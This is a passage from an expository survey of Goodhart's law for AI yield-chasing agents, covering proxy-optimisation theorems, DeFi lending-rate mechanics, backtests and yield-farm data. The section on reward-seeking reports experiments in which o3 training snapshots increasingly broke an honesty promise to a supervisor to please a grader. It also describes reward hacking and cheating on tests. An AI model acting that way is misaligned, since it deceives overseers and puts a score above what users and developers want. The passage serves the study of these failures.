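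With a finite list of policies, an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward does exist. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds to the original theorem the missing condition that the policies must not all lie on one line when plotted by how often they take each action in each situation. A choice between two pools shows why this condition is needed. If one pool is better, a proxy can only rank them in the correct order, reverse the order or rate them equal.

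The theorem guarantees that an unhackable proxy exists when an agent chooses one whole pool from a short list, but it does not help anyone find that proxy. A user with a limit on losses may still be better off with an agent that splits money between pools, because protection against the failure of any one pool may matter more to them than an unhackable proxy.

The definition is also very strict. An agent that maximised the quotes in the table would put everything in A, the best pool. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition "clearly too restrictive", and Skalse and colleagues say that a hackable proxy is far from certain to cause harm. They cite an earlier study by Pan and colleagues, who built flawed proxies by hand for nine settings and found reward hacking in five.

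### Why the true goal can rise and then fall

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) explains the pattern with geometry. Each policy is a point whose coordinates record how often it takes each action in each situation, with later actions counting for less. All the possible points form a solid with flat faces. A reward function is a direction in this space, and a policy earns more reward the further it lies in that direction. The true reward and the proxy are two directions with an angle between them.

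Suppose the agent starts inside the solid and moves straight in the proxy's direction. If the angle between that direction and the true reward's is less than 90 degrees, the true reward rises too. Eventually the agent hits a face and has to slide along it. Sliding still raises the proxy but may lower the true reward.

The same thing happens when an agent runs out of idle cash. Pool P has a quoted yield of 6% and returns 5% after losses, while pool Q has a quoted yield of 8% and returns 2%. The user starts with 10% of the money in each pool and the other 80% idle. The agent invests the idle money in whatever proportion raises the quoted yield fastest. After that, it can raise the quoted yield further only by moving money from P to Q.

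| Stage | In P | In Q | Quoted yield | Net return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 10% | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| No idle cash left | 44% | 56% | 7.1% | 3.3% |
| Highest quoted yield | 0% | 100% | 8.0% | 2.0% |

The last stage adds less than a point to the quoted yield and costs the user 1.3 points. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the proxy's gain per unit of distance always shrinks along the steepest path. The late steps therefore improve the proxy least, and they are also the most likely to do harm.

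This leads to a rule for stopping. Let *φ* be the angle between the agent's next step and the proxy's direction, and suppose the designer knows that the true reward lies within an angle *θ* of the proxy. The step can lower the true reward only if *φ* + *θ* is more than 90 degrees, which is the same as cos *φ* < sin *θ*. The proxy's gain per unit of distance is its length |*R*| times cos *φ*. So the agent should stop as soon as

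gain in proxy per unit of distance < |*R*| × sin *θ*

In the example, |*R*| is √(6² + 8²), or 10, and the true returns lie 31 degrees from the quotes, which makes the threshold 5.2. Investing idle cash gains 10 per unit of distance, which is above the threshold, but moving money from P to Q gains only 1.4. The agent therefore stops before making that move, and the user earns 3.3%. Karwowski and colleagues prove that on a path with shrinking gains, this stopping point gives the best guaranteed result across all the true rewards that *θ* allows.

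The guarantee is only as reliable as the estimate of *θ*. A designer who wrongly believed the angle was below 8 degrees would let the agent continue to 2.0%. Too much caution also costs money. If P and Q had really returned 5% and 7%, a designer who allowed for 31 degrees would have stopped the agent at 6.1% when 7.0% was available.

Karwowski and colleagues tested how often optimising a proxy harder first raises the true reward and then lowers it. They generated small artificial environments, such as grids, trees and random networks of states, and drew a true reward and another reward at random for each. They blended the two to make ten proxies at varying distances from the true reward, then optimised each proxy with increasing pressure. The rise and fall occurred in 19.3% of the experiments (30,400 data points). Their stopping rule prevented the fall every time, but stopping early lost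 between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. They recommend the rule mainly where avoiding the fall is essential.

The 19.3% counts any fall, however small, and nobody designed the proxies to attract deposits, so the figure does not estimate how often chasing APY backfires. The experiments do show that the effect can occur without an adversary or an especially bad proxy.

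Applying the rule to savings would require a believable value for *θ*. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it by measuring the true reward directly on some cases, even if that takes considerable resources. For a pool, that could take years, because serious losses are rare. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) goes further and argues that nobody can locate the turning point in advance. It is a position paper about general-purpose AI, and its conclusions about losing control of such systems rest on many further steps. But its narrower point that the theorem gives no stopping time without a bound on the proxy's error applies here.

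### Rare, enormous errors

Even an agent that only picks from a list can do worse by searching harder, if a few quotes are wildly wrong. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy as the goal plus an error. An error has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding a given size shrinks more slowly than any exponential as the size grows. They prove, under some technical conditions, that if the error is independent of the goal and has a heavy tail, and the goal's tail is sufficiently lighter, the expected goal approaches the average it would have with no selection as the selector demands ever higher proxy values. If the error's tail is thin enough and the goal has no upper limit, the expected goal instead grows without limit.

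If the error has thin tails, a very high score most likely comes from a good option with some luck. With a heavy-tailed error, such a score is far more likely to come from one freak error than from an outstanding option, so it gives almost no information about the goal.

A modified version of the earlier example shows this. True returns still average 4%, with a standard deviation of 1 point, but ordinary noise now has a standard deviation of only 0.5 points. Each pool also has a 1% chance that its site has annualised one lucky day's return, which adds at least 40 points to the displayed APY, and the amount varies widely. An extra gain of 0.1% on that day would be enough to add 40 points.

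| Quotes compared | Chance that a lucky day tops the list | Average return of the chosen pool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 4.00% |
| 5 | 5% | 4.99% |
| 20 | 18% | 5.37% |
| 100 | 63% | 4.82% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 4.00% |

Comparing 20 pools gains the user 1.37 points, but comparing 1,000 gains nothing, because the agent then almost always picks a pool whose yield was high that day by chance.

Developers of language models often try to contain such errors by penalising a model during training for drifting from its original behaviour. They usually measure drift by KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to each output. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty can fail when the reward has a heavy tail. A model can then reach any average reward with arbitrarily little drift, by behaving as before nearly all the time and very rarely producing an output with an enormous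 score. Similarly, a yield agent could keep the user's normal allocation on 99 days out of 100 and move the money on the other day to a pool with a quoted yield of 10,000%. Its average quoted yield would rise by about 100 percentage points, but the user wouldn't necessarily earn more.

Thin tails alone do not make a proxy safe. Kwa and colleagues examined two open-source reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training, and found that the scores looked mostly thin-tailed. But Gao, Schulman and Hilton had already shown that optimising a language model against a reward model's score for long enough makes its answers worse by a separate "gold standard" score. The decline was milder when the reward model was larger or had more training data. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation for a decline despite thin tails is that the reward model's errors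 depend on the goal.

They give an example in which the errors are thin-tailed and average zero for every value of the goal, but only middling options have noisy scores. The highest scores then all go to middling options. (The paper puts the limit of the expected goal at the average, though it works out at one standard deviation above. Either way, selecting harder stops helping.)

Majka and El-Mhamdi work out what such dependence does when the goal and the error are both normal. If the goal has variance *a*, the error has variance *b*, and the covariance between them is *c*, each extra point of the proxy is worth

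(*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + 2*c*)

points of the goal. The fraction is always positive when the goal varies more than the error. For pool quotes the opposite may be true. In the original example with 20 pools, *a* was 1 and *b* was 4, so the fraction turns negative once *c* falls below −1, a correlation of −0.5. That happens when worse pools tend to overstate their yields more. With a correlation of −0.75, the best of 20 quotes leads to an average return of 3.3% and the best of 1,000 to 2.9%, when a random pool would return 4.0%.

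This may be the more worrying case for yield agents, because it can happen without freak errors if the operators of weak pools add the most reward tokens.

Majka and El-Mhamdi also found that a heavier tail is not always worse. In their example where large errors go with low values of the goal, a parameter *b* (not the variance above) sets how quickly the error's tail thins out. When *b* is 3, demanding a proxy value ten times as high eventually divides the goal's expected value by 100. When *b* is 4, which makes the tail lighter, the same increase eventually divides it by 1,000. A designer therefore needs to know which pools have wildly wrong quotes, as well as how often such quotes occur.

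One remedy for a heavy tail is to cap the proxy, so that a quoted APY of 300% counts the same as one of 15%. Kwa and colleagues warn against capping the true reward. Financial returns are themselves heavy-tailed, and capping a trading agent's recorded profits and losses hides the size of the largest ones. If the agent's score can't fall below −10%, losing all of the user's savings counts the same as losing a tenth of them, so the agent has no incentive to avoid the larger loss.

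### Too little capability and too much

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) compares a highly capable agent with one that knows nothing. A designer has a true reward over outcomes, but the capable agent receives only a proxy that carries limited information about it. This agent knows its environment perfectly and chooses whatever policy maximises the proxy.

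Marklund and colleagues define two baselines. One is an agent that acts without any information, which mostly achieves nothing, good or bad. The other is an agent that expertly pursues an arbitrary objective, which can be much worse because it may rearrange the world in ways nobody wants. They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between the two.

They then prove a lower limit on how much information the designer must give the agent to stay above the threshold. The limit is the product of two factors. The first grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The second is 1 divided by the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. It reflects the need for fallback plans, since the agent may be unable to reach a given safe outcome.

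The size of the limit depends heavily on the values assumed. Suppose true rewards run up to 1, the threshold is 0.5, expert pursuit of an arbitrary objective scores about 0.01, and no particular outcome can be attained with a probability above one in a million. The formula gives 2.3 million bits, about the size of a small photograph. Marklund and colleagues suggest far larger numbers for a coding agent, where describing a single outcome might take terabytes and a plan might need millions or billions of outcomes.

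The theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another. An extension allows groups of outcomes to share a value, but the groups are still independent. This fits savings poorly, because someone who knows that losing 40% of their money in one pool would be bad knows the same about every other pool. A yield agent that can only deposit and withdraw also has far less power to change the world.

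Their result on limited capability carries over better. The agent starts from the best uninformed policies and is penalised for moving away from them, with the penalty again measured by KL divergence. They prove that for any positive amount of information, there is a proxy and a level of optimisation pressure at which the agent beats the uninformed baseline. They call this Goldilocks' Law. Together with the limit above, it means a moderately constrained agent can do better than both an uninformed one and an unconstrained one. The table of lucky days shows the same pattern, with the best result at around 20 quotes.

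Goldilocks' Law assumes finite numbers of policies and outcomes, and that some of the best uninformed policies may turn out better than others. More importantly, it proves only that a suitable proxy and level of pressure exist. It does not establish that a given proxy, such as APY, has a useful middle setting, or where that setting would be. To choose 20 quotes as the limit, a designer would need to know how common lucky days are.

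### Do language models follow the score or the user?

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how good a model's answers were, but not whether the model was trying to please its users or its grader, the automated process that scores it. Both kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what users want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell them apart.

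To test whether a model follows its grader, Højmark and colleagues train two copies of it on thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers. One copy's documents describe a grader that rewards one style of code and users who prefer another. The other copy's documents swap those preferences. If each copy's code shifts towards the style its grader supposedly rewards, the model is following the grader. The researchers use documents because a capable model might recognise a preference stated in the prompt as a test. They checked the method on models trained by other means to please a particular party. On short programming tasks, it identified the right party each time.

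They then applied it to snapshots from the training of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The snapshots come from a run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training, so they are not the o3 that OpenAI released. In one test, the model has promised a supervisor to be honest and can complete its task only by breaking the promise. The documents say either that the grader rewards completing tasks and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, or the reverse. The figures show how often the model broke its promise, from about 300 runs each:

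| Snapshot | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 |

Across 14 coding evaluations, later training snapshots also favoured the grader more on matters of style. The results changed comparatively little when the documents set two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, against each other. Training on cheating at tests raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 points in a separate open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b.

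This is good evidence that training harder on a score can make a model more responsive to whatever it has learned about the score, at the expense of what its developers want. The trend was stronger on some tasks than others, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the coding settings they tested. They also suspect the documents made honesty more prominent in general, because both versions reduced promise-breaking well below its usual rate on the early snapshot.

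The experiment involved no money. A language-model yield agent could face a similar conflict if its operator judged it by APY while its user asked it to keep the savings accessible. We would have to test such an agent to know whether it would put APY ahead of the user's request.

### Training on a proxy and pursuing one at run time

Much of this work is about training, in which a program changes over many rounds to score higher on a proxy. A yield agent may not have been trained at all. It may optimise APY only at run time, either by following a fixed rule that moves money to the highest quote or by solving for the best allocation from scratch every hour.

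A language-model agent has usually been trained to raise a score, but that score was probably not APY. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), the score usually comes from people's preferences between answers, another model's judgements, or automatic checks such as unit tests. If a user asks for the best yield, the agent applies whatever habits it learned from those scores to APY, a new proxy given in its instructions.

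The results that depend on a training process, including those about drift from an original model and the o3 experiment, therefore have little relevance to a simple rule-based agent, but the results about selection apply to it directly. A freak quote misleads a ten-line script as easily as a language model, and an optimiser that ignores lock-ups will accept them in exchange for a higher yield, whether or not it was trained. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* similarly suggests that the harmful form of the law may affect almost any algorithm, even one without machine learning, if the algorithm changes the complex environment it works in.

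Early stopping takes a different form at run time, when there may be no training to cut short. A designer can instead limit how many pools the agent compares, limit how far it moves from a default allocation, or require a minimum gain before another move. Karwowski and colleagues' theorem supports requiring a minimum gain when returns are proportional to the amounts invested. It would not cover a vault so large that its deposits change the rates.

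None of these experiments compares an agent told to maximise APY with one given the user's full goal. A direct test would give two copies of the same agent the same balance and pools. One would be told only to maximise APY, while the other would also be given the user's withdrawal date, minimum balance and accepted risk. The test would compare how much each user could withdraw on that date, then repeat the comparison with longer lists of pools to see whether more choice worsened the first agent's results.

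In live markets, an experimenter would need about 2,300 independent years of results for each version of the agent to distinguish a 1% annual chance of losing the deposit from a 2% chance at the usual statistical standards. A simulation could produce those results in an afternoon, but the experimenter would have to decide in advance which pools fail and how often.

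## What interest-rate models and backtests show about chasing the top rate

The formula for a pool's rate is public code, so anyone can calculate how a deposit will change the rate. This makes the causal variant of Goodhart's law unusually easy to study in lending. The calculation also shows when the highest quoted rate is worth following, although nobody knows in advance which pools will fail.

### How a pool sets its rate

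Suppose depositors have supplied *S* dollars to a pool, and borrowers hold *B* of those dollars at an annual rate *b*. The borrowers owe *B* × *b* a year. The pool shares that interest among all *S* dollars, including the idle ones, so depositors earn

*s* = *B* × *b* / *S* = *u* × *b*

where *u* = *B* / *S* is the utilisation. Some protocols keep part of the interest as a fee, but the examples here assume no fee.

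In many pools the borrowing rate follows a "kinked" curve, which rises gently until utilisation reaches a target and steeply after that. The steep part gives borrowers a reason to repay, and new depositors a reason to come, when little idle cash is left. Morpho, a protocol for creating separate lending markets, uses a version that also moves up and down over time. According to Morpho's *Interest Rate Models*, the target is 90% and the steepness is 4, which means that the borrowing rate at full utilisation is four times the rate at the target. Gauntlet's *Morpho Adaptive Curve IRM*, a guide from a firm that runs vaults, gives the whole formula. If *r* is the borrowing rate at the target, then

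*b* = *r* × (0.25 + 0.75 × *u* / 0.9) when *u* is below 90%

*b* = *r* × (1 + 3 × (*u* − 0.9) / 0.1) when *u* is 90% or more

With *r* at 5%, the curve looks like this:

| Utilisation | Borrowers pay | Depositors earn | Share of deposits still idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3.75% | 2.25% | 40% |
| 80% | 4.58% | 3.67% | 20% |
| 90% | 5.00% | 4.50% | 10% |
| 95% | 12.50% | 11.88% | 5% |
| 100% | 20.00% | 20.00% | None |

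Under the interest-rate formula, depositors earn the most when all the cash in a pool is lent out and none of them can withdraw. If two pools are otherwise identical, an agent that ranks by rate will therefore always choose the one with less cash available. This happens even without luck, manipulation or bad collateral.

The quoted rate also keeps rising while the money is stuck. Morpho's *Interest Rate Model* explains that the whole curve drifts upwards when utilisation is above the target and downwards when it is below. At 100% utilisation, *r* doubles in about five days, so the 20% in the table would become 40%. The contract caps *r* at 200%, which caps the borrowing rate at 800%. If utilisation stayed at 100%, *r* would rise from 5% to its cap in 27 days. Morpho's compounding formula turns an annual rate of 800% into an APY of about 298,000%.

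A high rate usually gets loans repaid when the collateral is sound. Borrowers repay, or lose their collateral to somebody who repays for them, and depositors can leave with the extra interest. But if the collateral has collapsed, nobody has a reason to repay. In *When the Peg Breaks*, Li and Xu (2026) studied what happened to lending markets after stablecoins and similar tokens lost their intended value. They found nine markets where the borrowing rate hit the 800% cap. On the abandoned loans they traced, the contracts had recorded $1.21 billion of interest that no one will pay.

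### What happens to the rate when the agent deposits

Suppose a lending pool has $10 million supplied and $9 million borrowed. At 90% utilisation, its quoted rate is 4.5%. A rival pool pays a fixed 3.5% and is so large that no deposit changes its rate. A vault has $5 million to deposit.

An agent that follows the quoted rate puts everything in the first pool and expects to earn $225,000 a year. But its deposit raises the supply to $15 million while borrowers still hold $9 million. Utilisation falls to 60% and the rate to 2.25%, so the vault earns $112,500. The existing depositors' $10 million now earns $225,000 a year instead of $450,000.

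A better agent calculates the rate after its own deposit. If it puts *x* million dollars in the pool, utilisation becomes 9 / (10 + *x*), and the curve gives a rate of

*s*(*x*) = 0.1125 / (10 + *x*) + 3.375 / (10 + *x*)²

The vault earns *x* × *s*(*x*) from the pool and 3.5% on the rest. Each extra dollar in the pool earns the current rate but slightly lowers the rate on all the vault's other dollars there. The vault should stop adding money when the next dollar would raise its yearly income from the pool by only 3.5 cents, which happens at about $0.74 million.

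| What the vault does | Amount in the pool | Pool's rate afterwards | Interest per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the quote | $5m | 2.25% | $112,500 |
| Ignores the pool | $0 | 4.50% | $175,000 |
| Deposits until the two rates match | $1.56m | 3.50% | $175,000 |
| Makes the best split | $0.74m | 3.97% | $178,500 |

The best split earns only $3,500 more than ignoring the pool, while following the quote costs $62,500. Depositing until the rates match gains nothing, even though the pool looked better at every step. If nobody else reacted, the vault that followed the quote would do even worse, because the curve drifts down at 60% utilisation. Its rate would fall from 2.25% to about 1.8% in five days.

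For a user with $10,000, the quote is accurate enough. The pool's rate would fall from 4.50% to 4.49%, and the user would earn about $99 a year more than at the rival.

### Optimising the split

Baude, Danos and El Khalloufi (2026), in *Capital allocation on decentralized lending platforms*, solve the general version of this problem. A lender has a fixed budget to divide among several markets and an outside investment that pays a fixed rate *r*₀. If the lender puts *x*₀ outside and *x*ᵢ in market *i*, the aim is to maximise

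*x*₀ × *r*₀ + Σ *x*ᵢ × *s*ᵢ(*B*ᵢ / (*S*ᵢ + *x*ᵢ))

subject to the budget and to a minimum and maximum for each market. The program is a numerical optimiser, with no language model and no training. It uses the rate after the deposit, so it avoids the vault's mistake.

One of their results is that a lender should never stop exactly at the kink. This may seem odd, since the kink is where the protocol wants the pool to be. Suppose borrowers hold $9.5 million of the first pool's $10 million, so that it quotes 11.88%. A deposit of $0.56 million would bring utilisation down to 90%. Just before that point, the rate is falling so fast that another dollar reduces the lender's total interest from the pool by about 2 cents a year. Just after it, the rate falls slowly and another dollar adds about 4 cents. The kink is therefore a low point between two better choices:

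| Deposit | Utilisation afterwards | Rate | Gain per year over the 3.5% rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.31m | 92.1% | 7.6% | $12,600 |
| $0.56m (the kink) | 90.0% | 4.5% | $5,600 |
| $1.02m | 86.2% | 4.2% | $6,900 |

In this example the lender does best by leaving the pool short of cash. But a borrower can do best by stopping at the kink. Baude and colleagues suggest that this conflict may make rates more volatile, though they do not test it.

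The low point can also trap an optimiser that only looks for nearby improvements. In five invented markets, a standard method left more than half the budget in the outside investment and earned 3.0%, while the exact solution earned 4.6%. On real market data the two methods gave nearly identical results, so the choice of algorithm seems to matter less than the choice of markets.

Baude and colleagues used real data from Morpho markets on Ethereum that lend the stablecoin USDC, covering 1 January to 1 April 2026. They simulated a lender who rebalanced every day, using one-day averages of the market figures to reduce noise. In one version, the lender chose among three markets from a cautious Gauntlet vault, and in another, among ten markets that a second Gauntlet vault had funded. The benchmark was a lender who left everything in the largest market, which accepts a form of bitcoin as collateral.

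| Strategy | APY on $100,000 | APY on $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Ten markets | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| Three markets | 3.3% | 2.4% |
| Largest market only | 3.3% | 2.2% |

Choosing among ten markets added 2.2 percentage points to the benchmark return with $100,000 but 0.6 points with $100 million, because the smaller markets could not absorb much money before their rates fell. If a vault advertises the returns it earned while it was small, new depositors may therefore be unable to get them.

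With the small ten-market portfolio, the optimiser on many days kept nearly all the money in one market, then moved nearly all of it to another when the ranking changed, a pattern engineers call bang-bang control. This is the correct solution to the problem as written, because $100,000 hardly affects any rate, so there is no reason to hold the second-best market. The optimiser did this much less with the three-market portfolio because those markets usually paid similar rates.

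The ten markets paid persistently different rates, which Baude and colleagues attribute to differences in collateral risk. If they are right, part of the 2.2-point advantage was payment for taking risk. But the formula that the program maximises includes only interest. The lender has to set a limit for each market, and Baude and colleagues do not study how to choose those limits. Without them, the program would put all the money into the market that other lenders trusted least, provided it paid enough. The program corrects the error in the quoted rate, but interest is still a proxy for the money that the lender can eventually withdraw.

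### When a move pays for itself

The formula above also has no term for the cost of moving. The number of days a move needs to pay for itself is

365 × cost / (amount × gain in yearly rate)

A gain of 1.5 percentage points on $10,000 is worth $150 a year, or 41 cents a day, so a move that costs $3 breaks even after about 7.3 days. With $1,000 it would take 73 days, and with $100,000 about 18 hours. If the agent expects to pay another $3 to move back, the higher rate has to last twice as long.

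Daily rebalancing can therefore make sense for a vault but lose money for a small saver. Someone with $10,000 who paid $3 a day to rebalance would spend $1,095 a year, about twice what they would earn at a 5.5% yield. On $100,000, the same daily cost would reduce the yield by 1.1 percentage points.

Investors usually know what a move costs, but nobody knows how long the better rate will last. *Leveraged positions on decentralized lending platforms* (Baude, Danos and El Khalloufi, 2026), a companion paper on borrowers, addresses this problem. In the strategy it studies, an investor uses staked ether (ether locked up to earn rewards) as collateral, borrows ordinary ether, stakes that too, and repeats. The paper divides the cost of a move by the time the investor expects to hold the new position, and suggests estimating that time from how long gaps between rates usually take to close.

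In a backtest on data from early 2025, rates fluctuated enough that the program would enter a position and leave it shortly afterwards. With a fee of just 0.01% for selling the staked token, hourly rebalancing did worse than plain staking once the investment exceeded $1 million, and daily rebalancing did worse above $3 million. A third version, which moved only if the expected increase in yield was more than 0.2 percentage points, still beat plain staking with $10 million.

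*RAmmStein* (Anchuri, 2026) gives a more extreme example from a different kind of investment. People who supply tokens to some exchanges earn trading fees only while the price stays within a range they choose. In a simulation with $10,000, one strategy followed a fixed rule and reset the range whenever the price left it. This strategy collected the most fees of any, $644, but it reset the range 344 times and paid $1,483 in costs, for a return of −8.4%. A neural network trained on fees minus costs reset the range 51 times, collected $389 in fees, and returned 1.6%.

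The test covered only two days, so the percentages are a poor guide to a normal year. The "net" return counts fees and costs but not changes in the value of the tokens, which can easily be larger than both. Still, the worst strategy ranked first by gross income, because income and costs both rose with the number of moves.

### When many agents follow the same rate

In all these calculations, only one agent moves money. Suppose instead that the $5 million belongs to 500 users with $10,000 each, and that each user has an agent reading the same rates. Every agent correctly calculates that its own deposit will barely lower the pool's 4.5% rate. They all deposit, and the rate falls to 2.25%, just as it did for the vault. Each user now earns $225 a year instead of the $350 available at the rival.

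At the next reading all 500 agents leave, the rate returns to 4.5%, and they all come back. If they spend half their time in each pool, they average about 2.9% before costs, which is less than they would have earned by never moving.

If the agents instead move one at a time and read the new rate before each move, about 156 enter the pool, its rate falls to 3.5%, and the rest have no reason to follow. *Thinking Fast and Slow* (2024), a paper on designing lending protocols, describes this equilibrium, in which lenders come and go until the pool is no better than their alternatives. The 500 users together earn $175,000, the same as they would have earned without the pool. They would earn the most in total, $178,500, if only 74 agents entered, but then each of the other 426 would have a reason to join.

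Tong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Interbank Lending Games*, prove similar results for banks that split their cash among borrowers. In their model a borrower's rate falls in a straight line as it receives more cash, between a ceiling and a floor set by the central bank. There is exactly one split from which no lender would gain by changing its own part, and at that split all borrowers pay the same rate. When every lender has cash to spare, that rate exceeds the floor by

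(ceiling − floor) / (number of lenders + 1)

With a floor of 2% and a ceiling of 6%, a single lender earns 4%, while nine lenders each earn 2.4%. The lenders reach this split if they adjust one at a time, or all together in small enough steps. The proof does not cover 500 agents who all move their whole balance at once.

Whether real agents would behave like the 500 depends on how similar their decisions are. Two experiments with language models suggest that those decisions can be very similar. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 50 copies of a GPT model repeatedly chose between two identical roads, where traffic slowed as more drivers used them. With an even split, each trip would have taken 60 minutes. When the agents knew only their own past journeys, nearly all of them switched roads every round, the same back-and-forth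 as in the example with two pools, and the average trip took 96 minutes.

A daily message naming the emptier road cut the average travel time to 64 minutes. When the message also warned that many others would see it and switch, about 96% of the agents stayed on the same crowded road and the average rose to 95 minutes, though any one of them could have saved 69 minutes by changing roads. Twelve groups of people stayed close to an even split. Agents from two other model families shifted in the same direction after the warning but did not get stuck on one road, so the size of the effect varies by model.

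A true message can also cause crowding. The later paper *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) describes experiments in which agents sent jobs to two servers, one of which had just recovered from a failure. In one test, nine agents remained, the recovered server could handle six jobs, and the other could handle two. Each agent saw the same correct record that the recovered server was working again. When the agents also knew how such a recovery works, all nine copies of Claude Haiku 5.5 chose that server in each of 24 trials, so six jobs got done when eight were possible.

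The researchers also tried giving each agent in a group a different number, without saying how to use it. In two other models, this spread out the requests and more jobs got done. Something similar might help yield agents, such as making them read rates at different times, but neither experiment involved lending. Another option is to put one program in charge. For example, a vault that held all 500 deposits could choose the $0.74 million split itself. *Worse Together* (2026) reports that separate agents for each user often did worse than a single coordinator across four simulated settings, although the result depended on the model and the setting.

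### What the backtests leave out

A backtest replays what borrowers and other lenders did without the simulated deposit. Its absence matters little for $100,000 but a lot for $100 million. A deposit that large would have lowered borrowing rates, which would probably have attracted borrowers and driven some lenders away. Both reactions would have raised the rate again, so the 2.8% may be too low. However, the optimisation treats Morpho's curve as fixed on each day, and a large deposit could have made the curve drift down over the following weeks. *Optimal risk-aware interest rates for decentralized lending protocols* (2025) models borrowers and lenders who respond to the rate and to utilisation, which is closer to what a test of a large vault would need.

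The lender backtest is also too short to reveal rare losses. An extra 2.2% chance each year of losing everything would cancel roughly all of the ten-market strategy's advantage over the benchmark. Yet a 90-day test would show no such loss more than 99 times out of 100.

The choice of markets has a similar effect. The optimiser started from a list that a professional curator had already screened, so its 5.5% partly reflects the curator's judgement about collateral. A program choosing from every Morpho market would have faced worse options. Resolv's stablecoin lost its peg on 22 March 2026, during the test period, but none of the ten markets lent against Resolv's tokens.

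## What market data show about investors and agents that chase yield

Records of real transactions include losses and reactions by other investors that a backtest leaves out. Most of these records cover people or firms who chose their own investments, but they are still informative about yield agents because many of those investors relied on the same kind of figure that an agent sorts by.

### Yield farms on PancakeSwap

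*Reaching for Yield in Decentralized Financial Markets* (Augustin, Chen-Zhang and Shin, 2024) examines 262 "yield farms" on PancakeSwap, a crypto exchange, from March 2021 to July 2022. An investor first deposits equal values of two tokens in a pool that other people trade against, and earns a share of the trading fees. The pool issues a receipt, which the investor can then deposit ("stake") in a farm to earn a reward in CAKE, the exchange's own token. The average farm offered about 81% a year, and PancakeSwap displayed these rates prominently on its website.

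It was much harder to find out about a cost called impermanent loss. When one token's price rises, traders buy it from the pool and leave the other token behind, so the investor ends up with less of the token that did well. If the two prices change by factors of *R*₁ and *R*₂, each dollar in the pool becomes

½(*R*₁ + *R*₂) − ½(√*R*₁ − √*R*₂)²

dollars, before fees and rewards. The first term is what the investor would have had by just keeping the tokens, and the second is the impermanent loss. Suppose someone deposits $1,000, half in a stablecoin and half in a token that then doubles in price. Keeping the tokens would have given them $1,500, but their share of the pool is worth $1,414. If the token instead falls by 80%, they have $447 when they could have had $600. The loss disappears only if the two prices return to their original ratio.

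Investors put more money into farms that displayed higher rates. Augustin and colleagues found 511 occasions when CAKE holders voted to change one farm's reward while the total reward across all farms changed little. On the day of the 50 increases, deposits grew by about 18% relative to farms whose reward had not changed. After a cut, deposits fell by 10–13%. Across all farms, an offered rate 100 percentage points higher was associated with about 6 percentage points more deposit growth over the following week. Recent impermanent losses had no measurable effect on deposits.

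These votes let the platform's owners attract money by raising the figure that investors sort by, as in the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law. But the owners mostly raised rewards for farms that had recently earned high trading fees, and tended to drop farms with few deposits or low fees. An increased reward on this exchange therefore did not indicate that a farm was otherwise unattractive.

### What the farmers earned

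Before costs, a portfolio of all the farms earned 0.15% a day more than US Treasury bills, compared with 0.07% for someone who just held the same tokens.

The farms that offered the highest yields had the worst risk-adjusted returns. Augustin and colleagues sorted the farms into fifths by offered yield. The top fifth paid about 0.40% a day in rewards and the bottom fifth about 0.02%, but impermanent losses also rose with the yield. After subtracting the return explained by each group's exposure to general movements in crypto prices, the researchers found that the top fifth returned −0.01% a day and the bottom fifth 0.07%. For someone who invested $1,000 for ten days at a time, trading costs reduced these figures to −0.08% and zero. A shortfall of 0.08% a day compounds to about 25% over a year relative to comparable crypto investments, though the investor would not necessarily lose money.

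Many investors did even worse because they never staked their receipts and so earned no reward. The top fifth returned −0.21% a day after allowing for the average share of unstaked receipts. A program that stakes every receipt would avoid this mistake, so −0.08% is probably a better estimate of what an agent chasing the same high yields would have returned.

The ranking of the farms is weaker evidence than it looks, because Augustin and colleagues sorted them by average yield over the whole period, which no investor could have known at the start. The period also covers just one boom and one crash, and the risk-adjusted return for all farms together was too small to distinguish from zero. The study excluded wallets that made more than 100,000 trades or used their receipts in other services' contracts, partly because these might be automated. The roughly 440,000 remaining wallets therefore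 mostly belong to people, who had an average of $7,732 invested.

These investors relied less on the displayed rate once they could see their losses. Yieldwatch, a tracking service, breaks down a farmer's past returns into price gains, impermanent losses, fees and rewards, but only for people who own its token. When Yieldwatch sold the tokens in March 2021, only bids above about $569 succeeded, and nobody could predict that cutoff. Augustin and colleagues found that the 148 bidders just above the cutoff chased yield less afterwards than the 86 just below it. The effect was no longer statistically significant when they widened the range to $300 on either side. In a separate comparison of token owners with similar non-owners, access to the service reduced yield chasing by about 58%. Winners of a random giveaway for a similar service on another exchange also chased yield less, but there were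 only 38 of them.

### Automated funds and reward programmes

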